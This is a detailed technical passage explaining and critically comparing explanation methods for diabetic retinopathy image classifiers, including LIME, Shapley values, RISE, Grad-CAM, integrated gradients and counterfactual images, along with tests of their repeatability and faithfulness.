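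Calculating the values exactly takes 2ᴹ runs of the classifier, which is out of the question for 100 patches. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates them with a regression like LIME's. It drops the penalty on large weights and gives each mask z′ the importance

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where s is the number of visible patches and C(M, s) is the number of masks with s patches visible. The importance is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly in those two cases. With three patches, the other six masks all have an importance of 1/3, and the regression returns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.

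KernelSHAP emphasises very different masks from LIME. With 100 patches, KernelSHAP gives the 100 masks that hide a single patch a combined weight of 1, while the roughly 10²⁹ masks that hide exactly half the patches have a combined weight of 0.04. Nearly all the masks that LIME's software draws hide about half the patches.

The difference between Shapley values and LIME matters in advanced disease. If an eye has 30 haemorrhages in separate patches, and any one of them is enough for the classifier to return 0.9, the Shapley value of each is 0.8/30, or about 0.027. LIME, if it counts all masks equally, gives each one about a billionth, because a mask that hides half of the patches almost always leaves some haemorrhage visible. The Shapley values are also small, but together they add up to 0.8.

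KernelSHAP has the same problems as LIME with filling hidden patches. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over everything the hidden patches might contain, given the visible ones. Computing that average for a retina would require a good model of retinal photographs. The usual shortcuts treat the patches as independent or use a fixed fill, even though vessels run from one patch into the next.

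### Why 0 and 0.4 are both right

Occlusion scores each haemorrhage 0, while Shapley values give each 0.4. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. Occlusion measures how much the classifier's output changes when one patch is removed and the rest of the photograph stays the same, and removing either haemorrhage alone doesn't change it. Shapley values divide the whole rise in output from 0.1 to 0.9 among the patches, and the two haemorrhages get equal shares because they contribute equally.

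A clinician who suspects that the dark spot in patch A is dust on the lens needs to use occlusion, which correctly shows that the classifier would still return 0.9 without the spot. Subtracting the patch's Shapley value from 0.9 would give 0.5, the same wrong answer that LIME's weight gave.

An engineer looking for a shortcut needs Shapley values. Replace the haemorrhage in B with the camera notch from the first section, and let the classifier return 0.9 if it detects either the notch or the haemorrhage. Occlusion gives the notch a score of 0 on every photograph that also contains the haemorrhage, so the fault stays hidden. Shapley values give the notch 0.4. (This assumes that the fill doesn't itself look like a notch.)

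### RISE

RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. It runs the classifier on many randomly darkened copies of the photograph, then averages the masks, counting each one in proportion to the output it produced. The score of pixel u is

S(u) = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(u),

summed over N masks. Mᵢ(u) is the brightness that mask i leaves at pixel u, from 0 (black) to 1 (unchanged), and x ⊙ Mᵢ is the photograph multiplied by the mask. E[M] is the average mask value. In plain terms, the score is roughly the average output when the pixel is visible.

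Petsiuk and colleagues made each mask from a 7 by 7 grid, switching every cell on or off with equal probability. They then enlarged the grid with smooth edges and shifted it by a random amount. The smoothing avoids the hard borders of LIME's patches, and the shifts keep the map from depending on one way of dividing the image.

If RISE uses plain on-or-off patches in the three-patch example, A and B score 0.9 and C scores 0.7. The empty patch, C, scores high because the other two often make the classifier return 0.9 when C is visible, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Subtracting the average output over all masks, 0.7, and doubling the result gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the same weights as LIME with equally weighted masks. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision*, argue that random masks are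 better than a sliding square at finding evidence in separate places. That is true here, since RISE distinguishes the haemorrhages from the empty patch and occlusion doesn't.

In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a classifier wrongly detected a cow in a picture of sheep, and the map for "cow" pointed to the only black sheep. Anyone can see that the animal is a sheep. But when a map points to a dark spot on a retina, the clinician still has to work out, without help from the map, whether the spot is a haemorrhage or dust.

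RISE is poorly suited to tiny lesions. On a 512-pixel photograph, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is about 73 pixels wide, or 1.9 mm of retina, which is wider than the optic disc. A finer grid has many more possible masks and needs more samples. Even with the coarse grid, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They report that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size, as the signs of DR do. RISE also fills masked areas with black, which works badly for haemorrhages.

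### Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build a map from the network's last convolutional layer. That layer produces a set of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the photograph the network found each pattern it has learned. Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how much the score y for the chosen grade would change with a small change in each cell of feature map Aᵏ. The average gradient over the map's Z cells becomes the weight of that feature map, and the weighted maps are added together:

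αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and map = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aᵏ).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map leaves out evidence against the grade. The calculation takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, far less computation than the other methods here. It requires access to the network's gradients and feature maps, which a clinic is unlikely to get from a company that supplies only the predictions. The map is also coarse. It has 14 by 14 cells on the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. If the map were stretched over a 512-pixel photograph, each cell would span about 0.9 mm of retina, over seven times the width of the largest microaneurysm. They compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 everyday pictures and found a rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. They treat this as evidence of faithfulness because older methods scored lower, but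 the agreement is weak. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, since it can miss a lesion when another lesion provides the same evidence.

Integrated gradients scores individual pixels. A plain gradient is close to zero wherever the output has levelled off, which is exactly what happens when either of two haemorrhages is enough. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a baseline image x′, usually black, and gradually fade the photograph x in. They add up the gradients along the way:

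IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the classifier's output and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). The scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. The method needs the network's gradients, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5% of the exact integral. It can mark something as small as a microaneurysm. But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for a black pixel and small for a dark one, so a black baseline plays down dark haemorrhages.

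Sundararajan and colleagues show the result for a DR-grading network on one retinal photograph. The coloured pixels lay on lesions, with negative scores inside each lesion and positive scores around its edge. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But if the lesions were dark, the negative scores could also mean that the network detects dark spots, because with a black baseline a pixel gets a negative score when brightening it lowers the predicted grade. A clinician could easily misread the negative centre as evidence against disease.

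Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are 0, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values attribute half to each. They call preferring one result "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because each method rests on different assumptions. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

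That argument doesn't apply to every disagreement. If LIME gives a weight of 0.03 to an empty patch because of random sampling, the weight is wrong. A map that highlights healthy retina because the fill looked like blood is also wrong. A team can tell such errors from legitimate disagreements only if it decides beforehand what the map should measure.

### Counterfactual images

When the classifier misses the disease completely, these maps have nothing to highlight. A counterfactual image instead shows what changes would lead the classifier to give a different answer.

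Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, produced such images for a classifier that separates eyes without DR from eyes with moderate or worse DR. Starting from a photograph x₀, they searched for the image that maximises the probability of the chosen class k while staying within a fixed distance ε of the original:

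x̃ = argmax log p(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The search also has to stay inside the visible part of the eye. The exponent p determines how the changes are distributed. With p = 1.5, the changes were few, strong and cartoon-like, while with p = 4 they looked more natural and covered larger areas.

Finding a counterfactual is almost the same problem as making an adversarial image. With an ordinary classifier, the search can rely on faint changes that have little to do with disease, and Boreiko and colleagues found the resulting counterfactuals "not very meaningful". They therefore trained a second network to keep its output steady when the input shifts slightly. Changing that network's output takes more visible alterations, such as adding or removing a lesion. The robust network was much less accurate, at 78.4% against 89.5% for the plain one on their main test set. Averaging the two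 networks' probabilities raised accuracy to 89.7% and still gave useful counterfactuals. On a separate collection, Messidor, the combination scored 87.9% and the plain network 89.5%.

The search strengthened existing lesions and sometimes added new ones when it pushed a photograph towards DR, and it smoothed lesions away when it pushed a diseased eye towards "healthy". On one photograph, raising the budget ε from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the probability of "healthy" from 0.74 to 1.00 as more of the disease disappeared. This is decent evidence that the classifier responds to lesions. Boreiko and colleagues also concluded that the classifier ignores an artifact near the optic nerve, because the search didn't change it. That conclusion is weaker, since the search makes the most effective changes within its budget and may not alter a cue that affects the prediction less.

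Their examples include a diseased eye that the combined classifier had wrongly called healthy, with a probability of 0.69. The smallest budget shown raised the probability of DR to 0.77. But the same budget took a truly healthy eye from a 0.77 probability of "healthy" to a 0.95 probability of DR. These are only two photographs, but they show that a clinician can't identify a missed case by how easily the label flips. The clinician could look for places where the search strengthened an existing faint mark, though Boreiko and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians can do this.

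The pictures can also be misleading. The search often hid lesions by painting blood vessels over them, and some "healthy" versions had new yellow spots, which a clinician might take for exudates. The study left out mild DR and used 224-pixel photographs, in which the largest microaneurysm is about two pixels wide, so it provides little evidence about the hardest cases near the referral threshold. The counterfactuals explain the combined classifier, so a clinic that uses an ordinary classifier would have to replace it to get them.

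Other researchers make counterfactuals with a separate image generator, which can produce very realistic pictures. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that this explains one black box with another, since the generator may have supplied the convincing changes. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs and a set of images that the classifier labels as diseased. It finds the pixels in those images that suffice for the diagnosis, then shifts part of the image being explained towards their values until the label changes. They tested it on brain scans and skin lesions, not retinas. They also argue that a counterfactual for auditing a classifier doesn't have to look medically plausible, because an absurd change that flips the label exposes a fault. That is sensible for an engineer, but a clinician with one patient's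 photograph has more use for a realistic change, even though it may also make a bad classifier look trustworthy.

The table compares the methods for one photograph and one grade, with LIME for reference.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Small lesions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | 1,000 to 10,000 runs | Limited by patch size | Random weights on empty patches |
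| Occlusion | Outputs only | About 400 to 4,000 runs | Good with a small square | Blank map when lesions duplicate each other |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | Many runs, as with LIME | Limited by patch size | Values distorted by the fill |
| RISE | Outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 runs | Poor | Noisy map when lesions vary in size |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps | One forward and a partial backward pass | Poor | Broad patches, no evidence against the grade |
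| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient steps | Good | Dark lesions played down by a black baseline |
| Counterfactual images (Boreiko and colleagues) | Gradients of a partly robust classifier | A separate search for each image | Uncertain | Invented spots and vessels |

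## Testing whether an explanation is repeatable and faithful

Before clinicians see any maps, the software's developers can run five checks, starting with the ones that take the least work. They can rerun the explanation method on the same photograph, measure how well the surrogate fits, hide the highlighted regions, scramble the classifier's weights, and finally plant a fault in a classifier to see whether the maps reveal it. The early checks can rule a map out, but a map that passes them may still be wrong.

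### Repeatability

The first check is to run LIME again on the same photograph with a new random seed, the number that determines which masks the software draws. The patches, the fill, the kernel and the number of samples must stay the same, so that any difference comes from the masks. The team then compares the top patches from the two runs. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

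J(S₁, S₂) = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|.

If two runs each highlight five patches and share three, J is 3/7, or 0.43. With more runs, the team averages J over all pairs of runs. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* calls this average reiteration similarity.

The index can be low even when LIME finds every lesion. In the earlier photograph with two haemorrhages and 98 empty patches, the haemorrhages take two of the top five places, and noise fills the other three with empty patches that usually differ between runs. Two lists then share two of eight distinct patches, so J is 0.25. If the team compares only the top two patches, J is 1. Running LIME 20 times and counting how often each patch makes the list is more useful. The haemorrhages would appear 20 times and nearly all the empty patches twice or less, so the software could leave the empty ones out of the map.

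Published measurements of LIME's repeatability disagree. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with 10 seeds on each of 100 everyday photographs. With the default kernel width and over 2,000 samples, the average Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4, meaning that two runs shared about 11 of the 20. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) also reports 10 runs on each of 100 images, but found a Kendall's W of 0.889, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement). Part of the difference comes from the measure, because W was calculated only for the 10 patches with the largest average weights, which noise disturbs least.

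The kernel, which sets the weight of each altered image, may explain more of the instability. Tan and colleagues attribute it to weights that are almost zero. In their formula, an image with 10 of its 20 patches hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the ridge penalty dominates the fit. But the original software uses the cosine distance, which gives the same image a weight of about 0.5, so the problem they describe may not occur with the software's default settings.

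Their remedy, GLIME, draws masks close to the original photograph from the start, and they report stable lists with only 200 to 400 samples. The kernel width matters here too. At a width of 0.25, their formula hides each patch about once in nine million draws. Taken literally, this means 400 masks of a 100-patch photograph would almost certainly hide nothing, and every run would return the same map, which would be repeatable but useless.

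### DLIME and other attempts to stabilise LIME

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the randomness from LIME, so every run gives the same explanation. It works on tables of patient measurements. It first groups the training records by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every record on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. For a new patient, it finds the most similar training record and selects all the records in that cluster. It then fits a linear regression to those real records instead of to randomly altered copies of the new patient's record.

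DLIME was tested against LIME on three public tables, covering breast cancer (699 records), liver disease (583) and hepatitis (80 complete records). For each table, the prediction for one randomly chosen patient was explained 10 times. DLIME's average Jaccard distance (1 − J) was always zero, while LIME's was 9% to 18% with a random forest and 39% to 58% with a neural network.

That zero follows from the design, and ordinary LIME with a fixed seed would score zero too. It doesn't show that DLIME's explanations are right. There is some reason to doubt them, because Zafar and Khan divided each table into only two clusters, so a "local" explanation covers a large share of all patients. For hepatitis, the regression estimated up to 20 weights from at most 64 patients.

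The clustering step doesn't carry over to retinal photographs because it needs each feature to mean the same thing for every patient, as the age column in a table does. Superpixels follow the content of each picture, so patch 37 may be a piece of vessel in one photograph and plain retina in the next. A team could align all the photographs on the optic disc and use one common grid. But haemorrhages can appear anywhere, so the regression would describe which parts of the retina tend to matter across patients rather than which lesion mattered in a particular eye. Zafar and Khan left images to future work.

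*S-LIME* (2021) keeps LIME's random sampling but uses a statistical test to decide when it has drawn enough samples. In the paper's demonstration on breast cancer data, LIME ran 100 times with 1,000 samples per run. It chose five features each time, but only three consistently. S-LIME suits photographs better than DLIME because it needs no data from other patients, but Tan and colleagues say it substantially increases computing time.

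Some medical imaging teams average LIME's results over repeated runs. *NeuroNet19*, a study of brain tumours on MRI, ran LIME 20 times and used the mean. Averaging 20 runs reduces the random error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, the same as a single run with 20 times as many samples. Teams should also report the spread, because the mean doesn't show how much the runs disagreed.

The spread can also differ from one finding to another. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) measured it for explanations that score medical concepts instead of patches, and the most repeatable concept changed with the dataset. *Multi-Modal Graph Neural Networks for Colposcopy Data Classification and Visualization* reports LIME's stability for each of five classes of cervical image, from normal to carcinoma. A retinal team should report stability separately for eyes with a single microaneurysm and eyes with advanced disease. There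 is no agreed way to do any of this yet. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, found no standard for evaluating them, and half of the work it covered was published without code.

### Local fit

A repeatable surrogate may still imitate the classifier badly. The second check is R², the share of the variation that the surrogate accounts for, with each altered photograph weighted by the kernel:

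R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the weighted average of the classifier's outputs and the other symbols are those of the LIME formula.

A low R² means the patch weights don't account for how the output changed as patches disappeared. The lesions may duplicate each other, as in the three-patch example, or the classifier may respond erratically to half-blank photographs. Hiding patches may also have hardly changed the output, leaving little to explain. In all these cases, the clinician shouldn't treat the weights as amounts by which the probability would fall. A low R² doesn't mean the classifier's prediction is wrong.

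A surrogate can have a high R² without matching the classifier's behavior. A regression with 100 patches and 150 samples would reach an R² of about 0.67 even if the outputs were pure noise, because it has two-thirds as many weights as samples. With 1,000 samples, the figure is about 0.10. The team should therefore measure R² on masks that it did not use to fit the surrogate.

Even when a high R² is accurate, the surrogate can miss a small lesion. Suppose a patch containing a haemorrhage has a weight of 0.4 and one containing a microaneurysm has a weight of 0.02. When masks hide each patch half the time, a patch's contribution to the variation in the output is proportional to its squared weight, so the haemorrhage patch contributes 400 times as much as the microaneurysm patch. A surrogate that ignored the microaneurysm would lose only about 0.25% of its R².

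### Deletion and insertion

The third check tests the map directly on the classifier. In a deletion test, the software hides the patches cumulatively, starting with the top-ranked one, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall early, so the area under the output curve should be small. An insertion test starts with a blank picture and adds the patches in the same order, and a larger area is better.

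The table applies both tests to the three-patch example, where the haemorrhages are in A and B and either patch alone is enough for an output of 0.9.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
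| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |

The deletion test penalises the second ranking for putting an empty patch above a haemorrhage. The insertion test doesn't, because revealing one haemorrhage is enough to restore the prediction. But deletion gives the second and third rankings the same score, even though the third is worse, so a team needs both tests. The team also has to hide more than the top patch, because hiding A alone doesn't change the prediction here, even though the first ranking is correct.

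The main objection to these tests also applies to LIME's own masks. Blanked photographs look unlike anything in the training set, so the output may fall because of the blanks rather than because a lesion has gone. Rahnama and Boström, cited in *LIMEcraft* (2021), concluded for this reason that random changes to an input aren't a reliable way to generate LIME's data. A study by Tomsett and colleagues, cited in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), found that the tests also rank explanation methods inconsistently.

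Several controls help. The team can hide equally large patches chosen at random and check that the output falls less. It can retrain the classifier on photographs with hidden patches so that blanks are no longer unusual inputs, although the retrained network is not the one the clinic uses. It can also fill the gaps with realistic retina from an image generator. *Inpainting Insights* tested two versions of LIME with generated fills, and their rankings agreed less between runs (0.852 and 0.723) than those of ordinary LIME (0.889). That is a small drawback if the fills are convincing, but a generator might also add a new lesion.

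These tests are biased in LIME's favor if they fill hidden regions of the image the same way LIME did. If a classifier responds to black patches as it does to blood, LIME's weights will reflect that error, and a deletion test that also uses black patches will appear to confirm them. Testing with a different fill would expose the problem.

### Scrambling the classifier

A map that explains a classifier has to change when the classifier does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps after each step. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining what it learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared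 its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how much of the network was scrambled. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't involve a classifier. This is a particular danger in retinal work because haemorrhages and hard exudates have clear edges. An edge detector would outline them in any photograph, and a clinician could easily find the result convincing.

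Looking at the maps isn't enough to judge the test. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, even though the rank correlation between the original and new scores had dropped to zero almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues don't describe LIME among the methods in that study, but their 2020 study includes a related test. They used LIME to explain predictions on pictures of clothing, first from a network trained on clothing and then from one trained on birds and dogs. The two sets of maps looked alike, with a structural similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) of 0.72, but the order of importance was very different, with a rank correlation of only 0.18. Some resemblance is inevitable because LIME's patches come from the photograph, not the classifier. A retinal team should also compare the change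 after scrambling with the change between two LIME runs with different random seeds, or it may mistake sampling noise for a pass.

The result can also depend on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. The test can disqualify a method, but passing it proves little, because even a meaningless formula that turned the weights into a pattern of dots would give a new map for every network.

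### Planted faults

In the checks so far, nobody knows for certain which parts of the picture the classifier used. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a classifier to rely on an irrelevant cue that they chose. If the maps don't show that cue, they are unlikely to show a real fault of the same kind.

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then labelled backgrounds without any animal with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background. They compared each method's explanation map with an ideal map that coloured the whole background equally and nothing else, and LIME's similarity score was 0.59. A more lenient ideal map weighted the background by the method's own map of the same background without the animal. LIME scored 0.88 against this one, and all 15 methods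 scored at least 0.78. So LIME does find a large, visible cue, as it did with the snow behind the wolves.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw its predictions with one of three gradient-based maps (LIME was not included) and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The median ratings for the three maps were 4, 4 and 3 when the classifier was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong place, but some still recommended the faulty classifier. When a classifier had other faults, such as mislabelled training pictures, participants rejected it mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Clinicians usually can't tell so easily whether a prediction about a doubtful retinal photograph is wrong.

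Mislabelled training data matter for DR because human graders often disagree. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same picture from a network trained with the correct label and a network trained with the wrong one. The maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so they would be a poor way to find grading mistakes in a training set.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used hand radiographs, knee radiographs and dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to pictures in one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to clean pictures and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network faulty if it switched in over 85% of cases and sound if it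 switched in under 10%. The table gives the similarity of the maps for the tag on hand radiographs. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture. The study did not include LIME.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tag visible, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
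| Faulty against sound network, no tag in the picture | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound network, tag visible, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but the value is almost as high when the network ignored it (third row), so an engineer could discard a good classifier. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues, from experiments with watermarks and image lightness, that a feature's prominence influences explanations more than its usefulness for the task.

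The second row covers an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault. Their numbers support this less clearly, since 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity on their own scale, so three of the four methods did produce different maps for the faulty network. But the engineer has no sound network to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of whether some explanations can reveal unknown cues, but it also evaluates them by comparing faulty and sound networks. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the cue was known.

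The 2022 study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Without explanations, they gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible irrelevant cues. The maps made people less confident, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group to reject it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defined beforehand.

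### Suspected and unknown cues

Explanation maps have exposed faults that researchers did not deliberately introduce. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues studied COVID classifiers using 746 chest CT images that other researchers had collected from published papers. Many of the COVID images had letters or coloured marks. One network, VGG16, had a validation accuracy of 83.1%, but on an image with a red letter D in the corner, LIME, RISE, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients all highlighted the letter. On images without coloured marks, the maps often highlighted the support under the patient.

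This is better evidence for LIME than the wolves and huskies example, because the fault was real and several methods agreed on it. It is weaker evidence than a planted fault would give, because Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues judged the maps by eye and didn't erase the letter to see whether the prediction changed. They found that one DenseNet network focused on the letter while another, with almost the same accuracy, focused on the lungs, and they conclude that a very small gain in accuracy can mean a drastic change in what a network has learned. The two networks' accuracies were 89.8% and 90.7% on 118 validation images, a difference of one image, and both scored 80.3% on the test images, so the difference between them was visible in the maps but not in their accuracy.

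They also knew about the letters and marks before they made the maps. Someone who already suspects a cue can choose pictures that contain it, explain the class it favours, and look in the right place. That person can also test the cue more directly without a map, by adding it to clean photographs and counting how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their faulty networks. Maps would be most valuable for cues that nobody suspects, but the evidence for them is weakest there.

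To find an unknown cue, an engineer first has to look at a photograph that contains it. If 2% of photographs have the camera notch from the first section, a random sample of 50 will include none of them 36% of the time. Drawing the sample separately from each camera and hospital makes this less likely. The map then has to highlight the cue. According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), it may not do so in every image, even when the classifier relies on the cue consistently. That paper combines the maps of many images into a table of named regions. On retinal photographs, such a table could show that the edge of the frame matters far too often. Without a summary like this, experts have to go through large sets of maps by hand, according to *RoentMod* (2025), a study of chest radiographs.

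A cue in a fixed position may be easier to find. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on pictures of cars with a 5 by 5 pixel white marker in the top-left corner. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the marker in 100% of marked test pictures. On clean pictures, it fell on the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. An engineer who noticed this could investigate the corner without having seen the marker. The camera notch might show up in the same way.

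Finally, the engineer has to recognise that the highlighted feature is irrelevant. This is easy when the feature is a red letter, but not every cue is visible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images where human experts could see no sign of it. If a retinal classifier relied on a similar signal, the map might highlight ordinary-looking retina, and a clinician would have no reason to question it.

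## What explanations of retinal classifiers have shown

Papers on retinal classifiers often print a few explanation maps as evidence that the classifier uses relevant parts of the image. Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, noted that earlier diabetic retinopathy studies typically applied one method to a small selection of images, and that none of them measured how good the maps were. A few examples can show that a map sometimes highlights a lesion, but a clinician needs to know how often this happens, and above all whether it happens less often when the prediction is wrong.

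### LIME on retinal images

Ngwazi, Ndlovu and Maguraushe (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, trained a small network, MobileNetV2, to assign the five DR grades, using 4,464 photographs from two public collections. Its accuracy was about 88%. They ran deletion and insertion tests on LIME and two other explanation methods. A good explanation map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

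LIME came last in both tests. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.29 for Grad-CAM and 0.21 for integrated gradients. On insertion, where higher is better, LIME scored 0.65, Grad-CAM 0.71 and integrated gradients 0.78. This is weak evidence against LIME, though. Ngwazi and colleagues don't say how many photographs the scores cover or how much the scores varied, so part of the gap could be noise. They also don't report LIME's number of patches, fill or number of samples, and a poor choice of any of these would hurt its scores. The test removed the top-ranked pixels rather than patches, which favours integrated gradients because that method scores each pixel separately. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same weight, so it can't rank the few pixels of a microaneurysm above the healthy retina around them.

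The paper is also careless in places. For example, the description of the computer still contains an unfilled placeholder, and the abstract names different comparison networks from the main text. Most of the network's errors were between neighbouring grades, but Ngwazi and colleagues don't report the scores for right and wrong predictions separately. They admit that they judged the match between maps and lesions by eye and recommend that ophthalmologists check it.

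Other papers use LIME for illustration. *A multi-class fundus disease classification framework based on self-supervised contrastive learning* shows LIME and Grad-CAM maps side by side for several eye diseases. It uses neutral pixel values for the patches LIME hides. Side-by-side maps can show that both methods highlight the same lesion in one eye, but not how often this happens.

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, so a sensible map should highlight the optic disc, which is far easier to highlight than a microaneurysm. *Deep learning classification of early normal-tension glaucoma and glaucoma suspect eyes* applies LIME to photographs of the disc and colours a region green if it raised the predicted probability. But when the disc fills much of the picture, a map can highlight it by chance.

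*Explainable AI based Glaucoma Detection using Transfer Learning and LIME* (2022) is more relevant to catching errors because it compares maps of photographs that a DenseNet network misclassified with the map of one that it classified correctly. However, the misclassified photographs were preprocessed and the correctly classified one was raw, so any difference between the maps could come from the preprocessing instead of the error. One correct example would also be too few for a reliable comparison.

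Researchers have also used LIME to explain classifiers of optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. *Demystifying Deep Learning Models for Retinal OCT Disease Classification using Explainable AI* (2021) describes a network that distinguishes three retinal diseases from healthy scans with 94.87% accuracy. It shows LIME maps of correct predictions from each class, with five and then ten highlighted regions. Ten regions cover more of a lesion, but they can also cover more healthy tissue. In the earlier example with two haemorrhages and 98 empty patches, the five extra regions would all be empty patches. The paper concludes that LIME will help clinicians overturn wrong results, but maps of correct predictions can't support that conclusion.

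### The Explainability Consistency Score

Van Craenendonck and colleagues measured how well heatmaps match lesions. They used 81 photographs from IDRiD, a public Indian collection in which specialists had outlined microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates and soft exudates. They trained three networks (VGG16, InceptionV3 and ResNet50) on other photographs, then explained their predictions with ten methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. All ten need access to the network's internals. They did not test LIME, so their scores are not direct evidence of how well it performs.

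To calculate the Explainability Consistency Score (ECS), the software first lays a 10 by 10 grid over the photograph, with each cell roughly as wide as the optic disc. For each cell, it adds up the pixels inside the specialists' outlines, giving rarer lesions more weight. Each pixel of haemorrhage counts as 1, hard exudate as 1.05, soft exudate as 5.77 and microaneurysm as 46.97. Microaneurysms make up only 1% of the outlined pixels, so they would hardly count without these weights. A microaneurysm of 20 pixels counts as much as a haemorrhage of about 940.

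The software then adds up the heatmap's values in each cell and compares the top 15 cells on both lists:

ECS = |E ∩ H| / min(15, n).

E is the set of 15 cells with the highest lesion totals, H is the set of 15 with the highest heatmap totals, and n is the number of cells that contain any lesion. If the two sets share six cells and at least 15 cells contain lesions, the score is 6/15, or 0.4.

The 30 combinations of network and method had average scores from 0.21 to 0.51 on the 54 photographs used for the main comparison. Grad-CAM on VGG16 had the highest average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.55.

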